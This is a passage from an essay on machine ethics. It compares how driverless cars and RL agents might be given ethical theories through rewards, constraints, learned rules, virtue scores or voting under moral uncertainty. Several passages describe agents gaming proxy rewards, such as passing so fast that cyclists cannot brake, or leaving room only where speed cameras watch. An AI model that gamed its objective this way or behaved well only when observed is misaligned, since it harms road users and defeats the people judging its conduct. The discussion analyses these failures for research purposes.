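The objection also applies mainly to machines that copy popular opinion, and less to machines that aim at the standard of a competent person. Génova and colleagues say that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, and that it is important that they do. But they think there is more to ethics than this, and that it begins with critical thinking and a refusal to conform. A car that has learned to drive as the locals do will never object to their habit of squeezing past cyclists, so someone else will have to.

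### Sparrow's three dilemmas

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, has a more radical objection, which would apply even if the machine's answers were excellent. It rests on a comparison of three stories:

- In "Life-support", Adam's father Zack lies in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they carry on, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and is torn. He installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.
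- In "Compound interest", Brian uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage.
- In "Engine trouble", Charles takes his car to a garage that a friend recommends, and follows the engineer's advice without further thought.

Brian and Charles seem sensible, while Adam seems shallow. If the advice turns out to be bad, Brian and Charles can console themselves that they chose reasonably, but Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

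Sparrow explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A calculation is the same problem whoever does it, but a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. The dilemma still has better and worse answers, and the person can't make an answer right just by approving of it. The weight of moral advice also depends on the life and character of the person who gives it, so a sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could give their words this authority, and no faces or bodies that could show whether they meant them.

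Sparrow concludes that no collection of ethical statements could serve as training data for a moral machine, because the statements lose their authority when separated from the people who made them. He also concludes that no decision could be a machine's own in the way that Adam's decision is his, because we cannot make sense of a machine whose life is blighted by guilt.

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) answers with a variation on "Life-support". Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, then realises that he knew his father best. Nobody knows Adam better than Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam takes Hal's advice about what would best fit his own values and his father's, and accepts that the responsibility remains his. Gogoshin thinks this Adam does nothing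 wrong.

However, the variation changes two things at once. The advice is now tailored to Adam, and Adam has thought hard before asking for it. The first Adam may seem shallow because he was lazy, and he might have seemed just as shallow if he had handed the decision to a priest. What Adam would do is also not necessarily what he should do. If he secretly wants his inheritance, an accurate Hal will take that into account too. Gogoshin admits that Hal might have no values of its own, and concludes only that there is no reason yet to rule out machines like Hal as moral agents.

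Gogoshin's other replies are more useful for thinking about cars. She argues that most moral failures have little to do with dilemmas. People usually know what they should do and fail to do it because they are selfish, impulsive or not paying attention, and it isn't clear that machines are especially prone to such failings. Remorse matters in people partly because it corrects their behaviour and shows others that they can be trusted. A machine might be able to detect and respond to what matters morally without feeling remorse.

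Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. That is most of what matters to a cyclist who meets a driverless car on a narrow road and is not asking it for advice. An instructor's label "wait" can also be useful for training, whatever sort of life the instructor has led, so long as waiting was right. Sparrow's argument is stronger on the question of who must answer for an injury. On his account the designers or users must, since all the ethics is theirs, and where the stakes are high enough this may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

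### The sociopathic soldier

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection is meant to hold even if machines became very good at picking the right action. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their central example. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not treat harm to others as a reason to avoid an action. He obeys orders, spares civilians and never uses more force than the rules of war allow. Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel that something is wrong with sending him to fight. They argue that an autonomous weapon would resemble him because it cannot act for moral reasons either, and that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons.

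Motives seem to make a moral difference in ordinary life. In an example borrowed from earlier work, one person gives Mary flowers to cheer her up and another gives her flowers to make her boyfriend jealous. Only the first giver is generous, even though Mary gets the same flowers from both.

This objection threatens driverless cars too. Purves and colleagues tried to exempt them because people build cars for peaceful purposes and cars rarely have to make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki finds neither reason convincing. Defending a country against invasion is also a legitimate purpose, and nobody has said how many lethal decisions a machine may make before its motives begin to matter. The claim that such decisions are rare is also doubtful if, as Krügel and Uhl argue, every manoeuvre shifts some risk from one road user to another. Purves and colleagues were not very troubled by the possibility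 that their objection applies to cars. They thought it plausible that no autonomous system could meet the standard for life-and-death decisions. They also regarded their objection as a strong reason against such machines, but one that could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons, and that some act out of hatred or revenge. A weapon incapable of acting for a bad reason may therefore be morally preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. The same could be said of drivers, some of whom pass too close to cyclists because they are angry with them.

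### What a road vehicle needs

A road vehicle mainly needs to do the right thing, and doing it because it is right matters less. A cyclist who gets two metres of room is equally safe whether the car's makers were kind, feared a lawsuit or copied a good driver. This functional standard judges a machine by its conduct, and it fits Allen and colleagues' aim of building machines that act as if they were moral agents.

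Reasons still matter practically, because what a policy responds to determines what it will do next. Two cars might both leave a cyclist two metres of room, one because it responds to the cyclist and the other because it has learned to leave more room wherever there is a speed camera. Nobody could tell them apart on a road full of cameras, so anyone who judges cars by their conduct has to observe them in a wide range of conditions, including roads with cyclists but no cameras. The car's behaviour has to depend on the cyclist in the right way, even if the car doesn't care about the cyclist.

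Robots may be able to respond even to blame by changing their behaviour, whether or not they feel anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, and that useful ones should be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately.

Designers can also make the task easier by restricting where the machine operates. *A case for "killer robots"* reports a reply of this kind by Burri (2018), who argues that armed robots need not be sophisticated moral thinkers if a conscientious commander sends them only into situations where they can recognise sufficient conditions for permissible force. They don't need to recognise every case in which force would be permissible. Similarly, a car could pass a cyclist only when the road is wide, straight and empty, even though passing is sometimes acceptable in other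 conditions.

Letting a machine act only when a list of sufficient conditions is met works well if holding back is harmless, but a car that waits may be blocking an ambulance. McDowell would add that any such list will have exceptions. For example, a car should not pass a cyclist who is waving for help, even if the road is wide, straight and empty. Restricting what a machine does makes such exceptions rarer, but this becomes less feasible as machines become more general. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good will have to make its own moral judgements.

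### Teaching an agent reasons

If examples alone don't make the lesson clear, a teacher can also explain the reasons behind them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated agent that learns from such explanations. The design extends earlier work by Baum and colleagues and uses the philosopher John Horty's logic for reasoning about what one ought to do. Dargasz wanted to avoid choosing an ethical theory, and modelled the agent on how people manage without one, by recognising reasons and deciding which takes priority.

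The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which link a fact to an obligation but allow exceptions. A rule is triggered when its fact holds. It is defeated when another triggered rule with a higher priority requires something incompatible. If two triggered rules conflict and neither has priority, the agent may follow either and picks one at random.

The test takes place in a grid world with two shores and a bridge between them. The agent has to carry a parcel from the northern shore to the southern one. People walk about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall in too. A "moral judge" watches. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the obligation that it neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. Dargasz illustrates the process roughly as follows:

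1. The agent starts without any moral rules. It walks past a drowning person to deliver its parcel. The judge replies with the pair "rescue" and "there is a person in the water", and the agent adds the rule that links them.
2. It learns in the same way that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push anyone off.
3. Later, one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge, right in front of the agent. The only move that leads to the rescue is down, onto the bridge, and that is also the only move that might push someone in. No move satisfies both rules, so the agent registers a conflict. It has no priority between them yet, and happens to choose the rule against pushing.
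4. A filter called a moral shield now removes "down" from the available moves. Among those that remain, the agent takes the one that best serves its delivery, and goes left.
5. The judge thinks that rescue should come first, and says so. The agent already has the rule about rescue, so it only records that this rule outranks the other one. The next time the two conflict, it will go to the rescue.

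The rule against pushing is a constraint, so the agent can keep delivering its parcel if it avoids the forbidden moves. Rescue is a goal, and while the obligation to rescue applies, a policy trained only for rescuing takes over completely. Dargasz trained three neural networks independently, one to deliver parcels, one to rescue people and one to predict which moves might push somebody off the bridge. The shield blocked any move to which the third network gave a risk score above 0.8. A program with fixed rules acted as the judge, although a person or a group of people could do this instead.

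Dargasz reports that in initial tests the agent learned to reason as intended from the judge's feedback, and its behaviour conformed to the obligations it inferred. The test world was small and its designer knew in advance which facts mattered, so the results mainly show that the parts can work together.

The feedback is the most promising part of the design, because it narrows down what an example teaches. An instructor who says "you should have waited, because the cyclist had little room" rules out the double yellow lines as the reason. Giving reasons is also closer to moral teaching as McDowell describes it, which includes talking about why something is the thing to do. Anyone who wants to know why the agent went left can look up the rule it followed, which answers part of Génova and colleagues' complaint about explanations.

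But the agent receives information directly from the simulation about whether someone is on the bridge or in the water. For McDowell, seeing which facts matter is central to moral judgement, and here the programmer has already chosen them. The agent also takes its values from the judge. Many people would say it is wrong to push one person into dangerous water to save another, and an agent whose judge held that view would learn it instead.

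The finished agent has a list of rules with a fixed ranking. McDowell says such a list cannot capture a moral outlook, although the judge can keep correcting this one. The ranking also doesn't depend on probability, so if rescuing people outranks not pushing them, the agent will risk a collision whether the chance of saving the drowning person is excellent or tiny. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem with the framework. In another version of Horty's logic, the ranking itself depends on reasons, so a poor chance of rescue could reverse it, but somebody would have to teach the agent those reasons too.

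## Writing an ethical theory as a reward or a constraint

Dargasz's agent takes its priorities from a judge, so its designer does not have to choose an ethical theory. Designers who have chosen one must turn it into an objective that a learning algorithm can use. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the research on ethical reinforcement learning published before January 2024. The most common method, used in 22 papers, was to change the reward function. About a dozen papers followed consequentialism and about a dozen followed deontology, but only four followed virtue ethics, which the reviewers consider harder to codify.

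### Adding up well-being

Utilitarianism looks like the easiest theory to convert, because it already tells an agent to maximise something. If uᵢ(t) is the well-being of person i at moment t, a utilitarian reward is the total for everyone the car affects:

Rₜ = u₁(t) + u₂(t) + … + uₙ(t)

With this reward in the formula for J, the best policy is the one that produces the highest expected well-being over a drive. But the formula can't be used to evaluate any manoeuvre until somebody decides whose well-being to include, how to measure it and over what period.

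Whether a utilitarian objective makes a car pass a cyclist can depend on which people and how long a period it counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing benefits the passenger by 4 units and harms the cyclist by 7, through fright and risk. If the objective counts only these two people, the total is −3 and the car waits. If it also counts three drivers behind who each gain 2, the total is +3 and the car passes. If it then adds the following month, in which the frightened cyclist stops cycling and loses another 10, the total is −7 and the car waits.

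Measurement is harder still. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, notes that consequentialists disagree about what to pursue, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences or less suffering. A car cannot observe any of these directly, so its designers might treat the cyclist's braking or wobbling as a sign of distress. A car rewarded for passing without making cyclists brake might learn to pass so fast that they have no time to brake. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards that combine many moral considerations into one number are prone to this kind of gaming.

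The period over which consequences count often depends on a technical setting called the discount factor, γ. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the most common form of the objective, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, an injury one minute away counts about 55% as much as an immediate one, and an injury ten minutes away counts about 0.24% as much. Engineers discount rewards partly to keep the total finite when a task has no fixed end. A utilitarian who thinks that pain matters equally whenever it happens would have to call discounting a mistake, although perhaps a small one for a car whose actions rarely have late effects.

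Even how to add up welfare is open to dispute. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) suggests bounded utility functions, so that no individual's welfare can dominate the total. Without a bound, a passenger who loses 1,000 units at every delay would outweigh 50 people who lose 10 units each. If the designers cap each person's loss at 100 units, the 50 people's combined loss outweighs the passenger's. The cap seems sensible, but it isn't part of classical utilitarianism, which should count all of the passenger's distress if it is real.

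### Penalties and constraints

A reward can depend on what the car does as well as on what happens afterwards, so designers can also use it to express duties. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty P for each duty that an action breaks:

score = benefit − P × (number of duties broken)

The alternative is a constraint, which removes the forbidden action from the options before the car compares benefits.

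Suppose the duty is never to pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, the benefit is the total number of seconds people save, and the penalty P is 100. If squeezing past saves the passenger 40 seconds and nobody is waiting behind, squeezing past scores −60 and the car waits. If nine drivers behind would also save 10 seconds each, the benefit rises to 130, the score is +30 and the car squeezes past. If P is raised to 1,000, the car still squeezes past once there are 97 drivers behind it. If the duty is a constraint, the car waits however long the queue is.

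If benefits are limited, a large enough penalty can act as a constraint. When no manoeuvre can save more than 500 seconds in total, a penalty of 501 always outweighs the time saved, provided the car can predict with certainty whether it will break the duty. Usually it can't. If the chance of coming too close is one in 100, the expected penalty is only about 5, so saving six seconds outweighs it.

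Uncertainty is a problem for constraints too, since a car that accepted no risk of breaking a duty could not drive. Makarova and Abbas therefore include probabilities in the duty. In their logic, a designer can require an agent to have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching its goal while avoiding a pit on the way. They concede that such thresholds may look arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable.

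A threshold still creates a sharp cutoff. If the limit is a risk of one in 1,000, a manoeuvre with a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 is as acceptable as one with no risk, but a manoeuvre with a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 is forbidden, even if it would get an injured passenger to hospital.

Constraints can also rule out every action, which is the more familiar problem. Suppose the car is following the cyclist when an ambulance comes up behind it, and the car's designers have imposed three duties: don't block an ambulance, don't endanger a cyclist and don't cross double yellow lines.

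| Action | Benefit | Duty broken | Score if every penalty is 100 | Under constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | Blocks the ambulance | −100 | Forbidden |
| Squeeze past | 40 | Endangers the cyclist | −60 | Forbidden |
| Cross the lines | 30 | Crosses the lines | −70 | Forbidden |

The constraints leave the car with no permitted action. The penalties do select an action, but it is the worst of the three, because they treat endangering a cyclist as no more serious than crossing a painted line. If the designers set the penalties at 300, 500 and 50 respectively, crossing the lines scores −20, by far the highest score. But the duties can then be traded off against one another, which a Kantian hoped to avoid. The designers could instead rank the duties, as Dargasz's judge does, or specify an emergency action for when nothing is permitted. A car's usual emergency action is to stop, which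 here would block the ambulance.

Constraints are still useful for separating a machine's tasks from the rules for how it may behave. Makarova and Abbas describe a care robot that reminds someone to take their medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly might lead it to do these in the wrong order, or to hurry the person over their coffee. They think it would be very difficult to design a reward that balanced all the customs involved, so they state the customs as logical conditions and keep the reward for the tasks. Their algorithm improves the policy in steps and enforces the conditions at each one. They prove that it settles on a policy that is the best among similar policies, although a better permitted policy may exist elsewhere.

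These conditions are duties only in form. Makarova and Abbas use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it maximises expected value, so each duty depends on a second, implicit reward. Kant, by contrast, thought that whether an action is wrong depends on the reasons for it and on whether everybody could act on them, and a rule about distances from cyclists contains nothing about reasons.

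### Testing an action plan

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) try to bring an agent's reasons back into the evaluation of its actions. They evaluate action plans, each of which states that an agent will do something when certain reasons apply. For a self-driving car, the agent is the designer of the car's software. Ethical principles, written in modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), generate a test for each plan. Whether a plan passes depends on facts, which machine learning can help to establish.

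Their generalisation principle descends from Kant. If C stands for the agent's reasons and A for the action, agent a's plan passes only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ∀x means "for every agent x". The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action. In words, a must be able to believe rationally that everyone could act this way for these reasons while a also does so and the reasons still hold.

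Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everybody did this, shops would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. Another of their examples is a plan to use an ambulance's siren and lights whenever these would get the ambulance to its destination sooner, emergency or not. If all ambulances did this, drivers might start ignoring sirens, which would no longer save time. Data on drivers can show whether this would happen.

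Two other principles apply alongside this one. The utility principle requires a plan to produce at least as much expected utility as any alternative that satisfies the other principles. Local custom affects expected utility because it affects how other drivers behave. In some countries, drivers join a main road without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move causes accidents, so a car should wait. The autonomy principle forbids plans that an agent must rationally regard as incompatible with somebody else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

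Kim and colleagues apply the autonomy principle to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car that another driver is following closely. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might manage to stop, even if this is unlikely. Not braking fails because the pedestrian would certainly be hurt, so the car should brake. This is probably the right answer in most such cases, but the argument takes little account of probability. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-hundred chance that the pedestrian would jump clear would seem to make not braking permissible. The utility principle might then forbid it, but only if somebody had estimated the harms.

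Kim and colleagues use learning only for facts because of the is–ought gap. They argue that purely descriptive premises never validly lead to a moral conclusion, so data showing that people approve of something cannot show that it is right. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and repeated the racism and misogyny some of them sent it. Learning from professional ethicists instead would not remove the problem, since research has found that irrelevant factors sway their moral intuitions too.

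Defenders of approximation can accept the gap if they openly state their premise that careful human judgements are usually good evidence of what is right. Kim and colleagues anticipate a cruder premise, that machines ought to have our values whatever those are, and reply that somebody would have to justify it. They are right, but their own three principles also need justification. These rest on the idea that a reason which justifies an action for one agent justifies it for every agent in the same position, and Kim and colleagues say that they do not defend the principles in the paper. Both approaches therefore need a moral premise that no data can supply.

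The hybrid is also limited in practice because its tests apply only to explicit if–then plans. The part of the software that makes ethical decisions must therefore consist of such plans. A trained policy contains no stated reasons, so engineers would have to extract approximate rules from it and test those.

### Scoring character

Virtue ethics offers neither a quantity to maximise nor a list of forbidden acts. Berberich and Diepold (2018) argued in *The Virtuous Machine* that it still suits machine learning, because Aristotle thought people become virtuous through practice. They proposed that a machine's moral reward should come from people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions and observing admirable people. Stenseke objects that people may disagree strongly about who is admirable, and that defining virtues as the traits of virtuous people is circular.

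Stenseke's own design starts from eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, and treats virtues as the traits that help an agent to achieve it. In the machine, eudaimonia becomes a reward function. Its designers choose what the reward measures, which might be praise from others or food given away. The machine then works as follows:

1. An input network classifies the situation and decides which virtue it calls for. For example, a person in danger calls for courage.
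2. The network for that virtue chooses an action.
3. An outcome network works out what happened as a result.
4. The reward function checks whether the outcome brought the agent closer to its goal.
5. A learning system strengthens or weakens the virtue accordingly. Stenseke calls this part phronesis, after Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

In the simplest version, each virtue is a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice at one end to recklessness at the other, following Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between two vices.

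*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) tested the design in a simulation called BridgeWorld. One hundred agents live on a central island and cross bridges to find food, which grows on only one of four other islands at a time. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the sea, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for some. An agent's courage, honesty and generosity determine how it responds to others in these situations.

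The current has a random strength s between −1 and +1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than s. If the attempt fails, both agents die. Assuming all strengths are equally likely, the chance of failure is (1 + s)/2, so a rescue attempt leads to 1 + s deaths on average, compared with one if nobody tries. Attempting a rescue therefore saves lives on average only when s is below zero, so the ideal courage for an agent that wants to minimise deaths in such an encounter is zero. An agent with a courage of 0.6 would attempt a rescue when s is 0.5, although it would succeed only a quarter of the time.

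Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 cycles. In some versions, agents could also copy the virtues of "exemplars", agents with the same goal who had achieved more of it.

| What the agents' reward favoured | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfishness | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfishness and selflessness | 1.84 | 1.80 |

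Praise helped only a little, partly because the agents praised each other for bravery and generosity even when these were reckless. Among selfish agents, learning from the most successful agents made outcomes worse. The learning method was the same in each case, so the results depended heavily on how the designer defined flourishing.

Stenseke considers the objection that this approach is consequentialism in disguise, since outcomes drive the learning, and replies that outcomes only train the agent, while its character produces its actions. But the same is true of nearly every policy trained with rewards, including one trained to maximise profit. Mathematically, Stenseke's agent maximises an expected total of rewards, as other reinforcement learners do. It adds a set of separate, named dispositions that a person can inspect. Stenseke also admits that the death rate is a crude and rather utilitarian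 way to judge the agents, and that it leaves out values such as equality, respect and justice.

Character is hard to score because a patient car may drive just like one that has learned that passing rarely helps. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend testing whether the behaviour lasts when the incentives or the other agents change. A patient car, for example, would still wait if its passenger offered a bonus for arriving early. This works as a test, but it is hard to turn into a reward because any training signal for patience becomes another incentive.

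One method that they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, skips outcomes and rewards resemblance to a virtuous model:

objective = expected reward − λL

Here L measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the model's, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose the model waits behind cyclists 90% of the time and passes 10% of the time, while the car waits 60% and passes 40%. Both probabilities are off by 0.3, so L, the average squared difference, is 0.09. If λ is 100, the car loses 9 points. Its total would still rise if passing more often earned it 10, so the method is another penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Somebody also has to write the virtuous model, which Ghasemi and Crowley expect to be difficult for complex tasks.

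Virtues can also conflict, as when telling a painful truth would be honest but staying silent would be compassionate. Stenseke suggests that the system could follow the virtue with the higher weight, such as 0.6 over 0.4, or that a network could learn which virtue each situation calls for. BridgeWorld avoids such conflicts by linking each kind of request to a single virtue. McDowell, who rejected fixed rankings, would probably prefer the trained network.

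### One number for many reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, approach the problem from the other end. They take the standard parts of a reinforcement learner and ask which moral concepts each part can express, whatever the theory. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that morality shares with other standards, such as law and self-interest, and distinguish four main families of concept:

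- Deontic concepts, such as right, wrong and permissible, do not come in degrees.
- Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad and better, do.
- Fittingness concepts, such as justified and appropriate, concern whether an agent responds to a situation in the right way. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets this right. Someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not.
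- Reasons are facts that count for or against an action.

Some of these ethical concepts correspond to parts of a learner more closely than others. A move in a given situation is good if its reward is positive, and better than another if its reward is higher. A move is right if it belongs to the best policy, so it can be right even if its immediate reward is bad, as when a car loses time now to avoid a crash later. Knoks and Slavkovik also call a move fitting if it belongs to the best policy. This seems to lose the distinction in their own example, because a policy could include the right move for a reason as irrelevant as brown eyes.

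The reward comes in degrees, so it can express how good a move is, or how strongly something counts in its favour. But most choices are good in one way and bad in another, and a single number can't show both. Going for a run, for example, is healthy but unpleasant. Suppose one pass saves other people 10 units of delay but delays a cyclist by 7, and another saves 3 and delays nobody. Both have a reward of 3, but in the first case the cyclist has a complaint, and a considerate driver would at least wave an apology.

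A reason that is outweighed is still a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise explains why the rescuer should apologise to the friend. An agent trained only on a total score that combines these reasons has no record that it owes an apology.

Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that the moral reward should be separate from the reward for the machine's task. One of their examples is an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues with the video game Pac-Man, where the ethical rule was not to eat ghosts even though this earns points. The system used demonstrations of the desired play to infer a reward, which included about −0.97 for eating a ghost and +0.55 for clearing the board. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that this mixes morality with success at the game, so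 nobody can say what the moral policy would be on its own.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward and rank the values. The agent first does as well as it can on the top value, then on the next, and so on. Having several rewards makes it possible to represent several reasons, but Knoks and Slavkovik object, as McDowell would, that the order of importance should be able to change with the situation. They are also uneasy that the ranking includes the agent's own achievement, because unless that comes last, the agent will sometimes put its task before a moral value.

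Keeping several rewards separate postpones the decision about how to combine them. Suppose driving policy A scores 9 for safety and 4 for speed, B scores 7 and 8, and C scores 6 and 7. B beats C on both, so C can be ruled out. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much safety to give up for more speed. Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether reinforcement learning can avoid turning the rewards back into a single number. Even if it can't, anyone examining the car could see from the separate scores what it had given up.

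Separating the moral reward from the task reward also favors some ethical theories over others. A utilitarian already counts the passenger's time in the moral total, as part of everyone's well-being, so adding a task reward for arriving early counts it twice. The separation suits theories in which morality limits the pursuit of other goals.

### Approximating the theory

Stenseke warns that people who build rules and utility functions into machines risk cherry-picking features of a theory. The labels in the research literature are correspondingly loose, and a system labelled deontological or consequentialist may not match what most Kantians or utilitarians mean by their theory. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most papers did not state which moral theory they followed, so the reviewers had to infer it. They classed a system as deontological if its designers had written down social norms,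 even if it then maximised a utility function. They classed most systems without such norms as consequentialist.

Encoding a theory therefore approximates it before training begins. Training adds a further gap, because the finished policy usually falls short of the highest possible reward. Engineers can estimate that gap by comparing scores, but the scores don't measure how far the reward departs from the theory, because the reward is the only standard the algorithm has.

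To find that distance, designers have to look at what the car does. They learn that a penalty of 100 is too low by noticing that the car squeezes past a cyclist when nine drivers are waiting behind, and judging that it shouldn't. Nothing in Kant's writings shows this. The designers are then setting the theory's numbers using human judgement about cases, which the theory was supposed to replace.

The theory still affects what the designer may do next. A utilitarian can raise the penalty but must still give the queue's length some weight, while a Kantian may decide that it should have none.

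## Training one agent on several theories

A designer who cannot decide whether the queue behind the cyclist should count at all could train the car on both theories. Moral uncertainty means being unsure which ethical theory is right, and people often express it as a degree of belief in each theory, such as 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that combining ethical frameworks has become more popular among alignment researchers because no single theory seems adequate.

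Training one agent on several theories is a middle position between giving it a complete moral theory and having it imitate people's moral judgments. The designer does not have to know which principles are correct, and the agent can still depart from popular opinion where the theories do. But the designer needs numbers that the theories do not provide.

### Expected choice-worthiness

The usual way to combine theories starts with each theory's score for an action, called its choice-worthiness. The expected choice-worthiness of action a is the average of these scores, weighted by the degree of belief in each theory:

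EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

Here Wᵢ(a) is theory i's score for action a, and Cᵢ is the degree of belief in that theory. The degrees of belief add up to 1. A designer can use EC directly as a reward function.

The standard test case is the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on both theories. The utilitarian score for diverting is +4, the net number of lives saved. The duty-based score is −k, because the agent would be killing someone. With beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, diverting scores

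0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × k = 2.4 − 0.4k

The agent diverts the trolley if k is less than 6 and does nothing if k is more than 6. At k = 6, breaking the duty lowers the reward as much as losing six lives. Neither theory gives a way to tell whether that weighting is right, since utilitarianism has no unit for broken duties and a rule against killing doesn't include a number of lives that would outweigh breaking it.

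In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents on the trolley problem with the duty scored at −1 and again at −10. The agents behaved very differently, even though both versions rank the actions identically and a believer in the duty has no reason to prefer either. In the example above, the agent diverts the trolley when k = 1 and does nothing when k = 10.

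### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman were the first to develop working reinforcement learning algorithms for moral uncertainty. They wanted each theory's influence to depend on the degree of belief in it, regardless of the size of its scores. They called this proportional say and devised two voting systems to achieve it.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes. At every step, each network votes for or against each possible action. The program multiplies each network's votes by the degree of belief in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The networks train against each other, each learning to get the best results by its own theory's standard. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

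The networks learned to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each used its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more belief always won, whether diverting the trolley would save one extra person or nine. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the networks sometimes saved votes for the second, which made the first decision more sensitive to the number of lives at stake.

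Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from the scores. The program divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets. Multiplying all the duty scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the votes stay the same.

To see how this works, suppose that half of the agent's trolley problems have five people on the main track and half have two. The utilitarian score for diverting is then +4 or +1, and the typical spread of the utilitarian scores is about 1.46. The spread of the duty scores is k/2. With five people on the track, diverting beats doing nothing by

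0.6 × 4/1.46 − 0.4 × k/(k/2) ≈ 1.65 − 0.8 = 0.85

With two people, it loses by about 0.39. The agent diverts the trolley only when more lives are at stake, and k no longer appears in the calculation.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested whether the agents could compromise. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or let it hit X people.

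| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Switching is not the best option under either theory, but it avoids the worst outcome under both. With variance voting, the agent switched when the degrees of belief in the two theories were fairly close. With Nash voting, it essentially never switched, except when the networks had trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

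Variance voting has a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem, scored at −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the duty-based one. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The program divides the utilitarian scores by their spread, which the doomsday action greatly widens, so the difference between one death and five shrinks almost to nothing.

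Arrow's theorem makes some such flaw hard to avoid. The table compares the methods, and its first column follows from the formula for EC.

| Property | Expected choice-worthiness | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by a theory's scale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive to what is at stake | Yes | Only with later decisions to save votes for | Yes |
| Can choose a compromise | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
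| Never picks an action that every theory ranks below another | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Unaffected by adding an option nobody wants | Yes | Probably | No |

Expected choice-worthiness does well on everything except the first row, because it assumes that somebody has already put the theories on a common scale.

An agent could also give each theory proportional influence by choosing one at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to its degrees of belief. But if the agent has a degree of belief of 0.001 in a theory that favours disaster, it has a 63% chance of following that theory at least once in 1,000 decisions.

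### The lie to the guard

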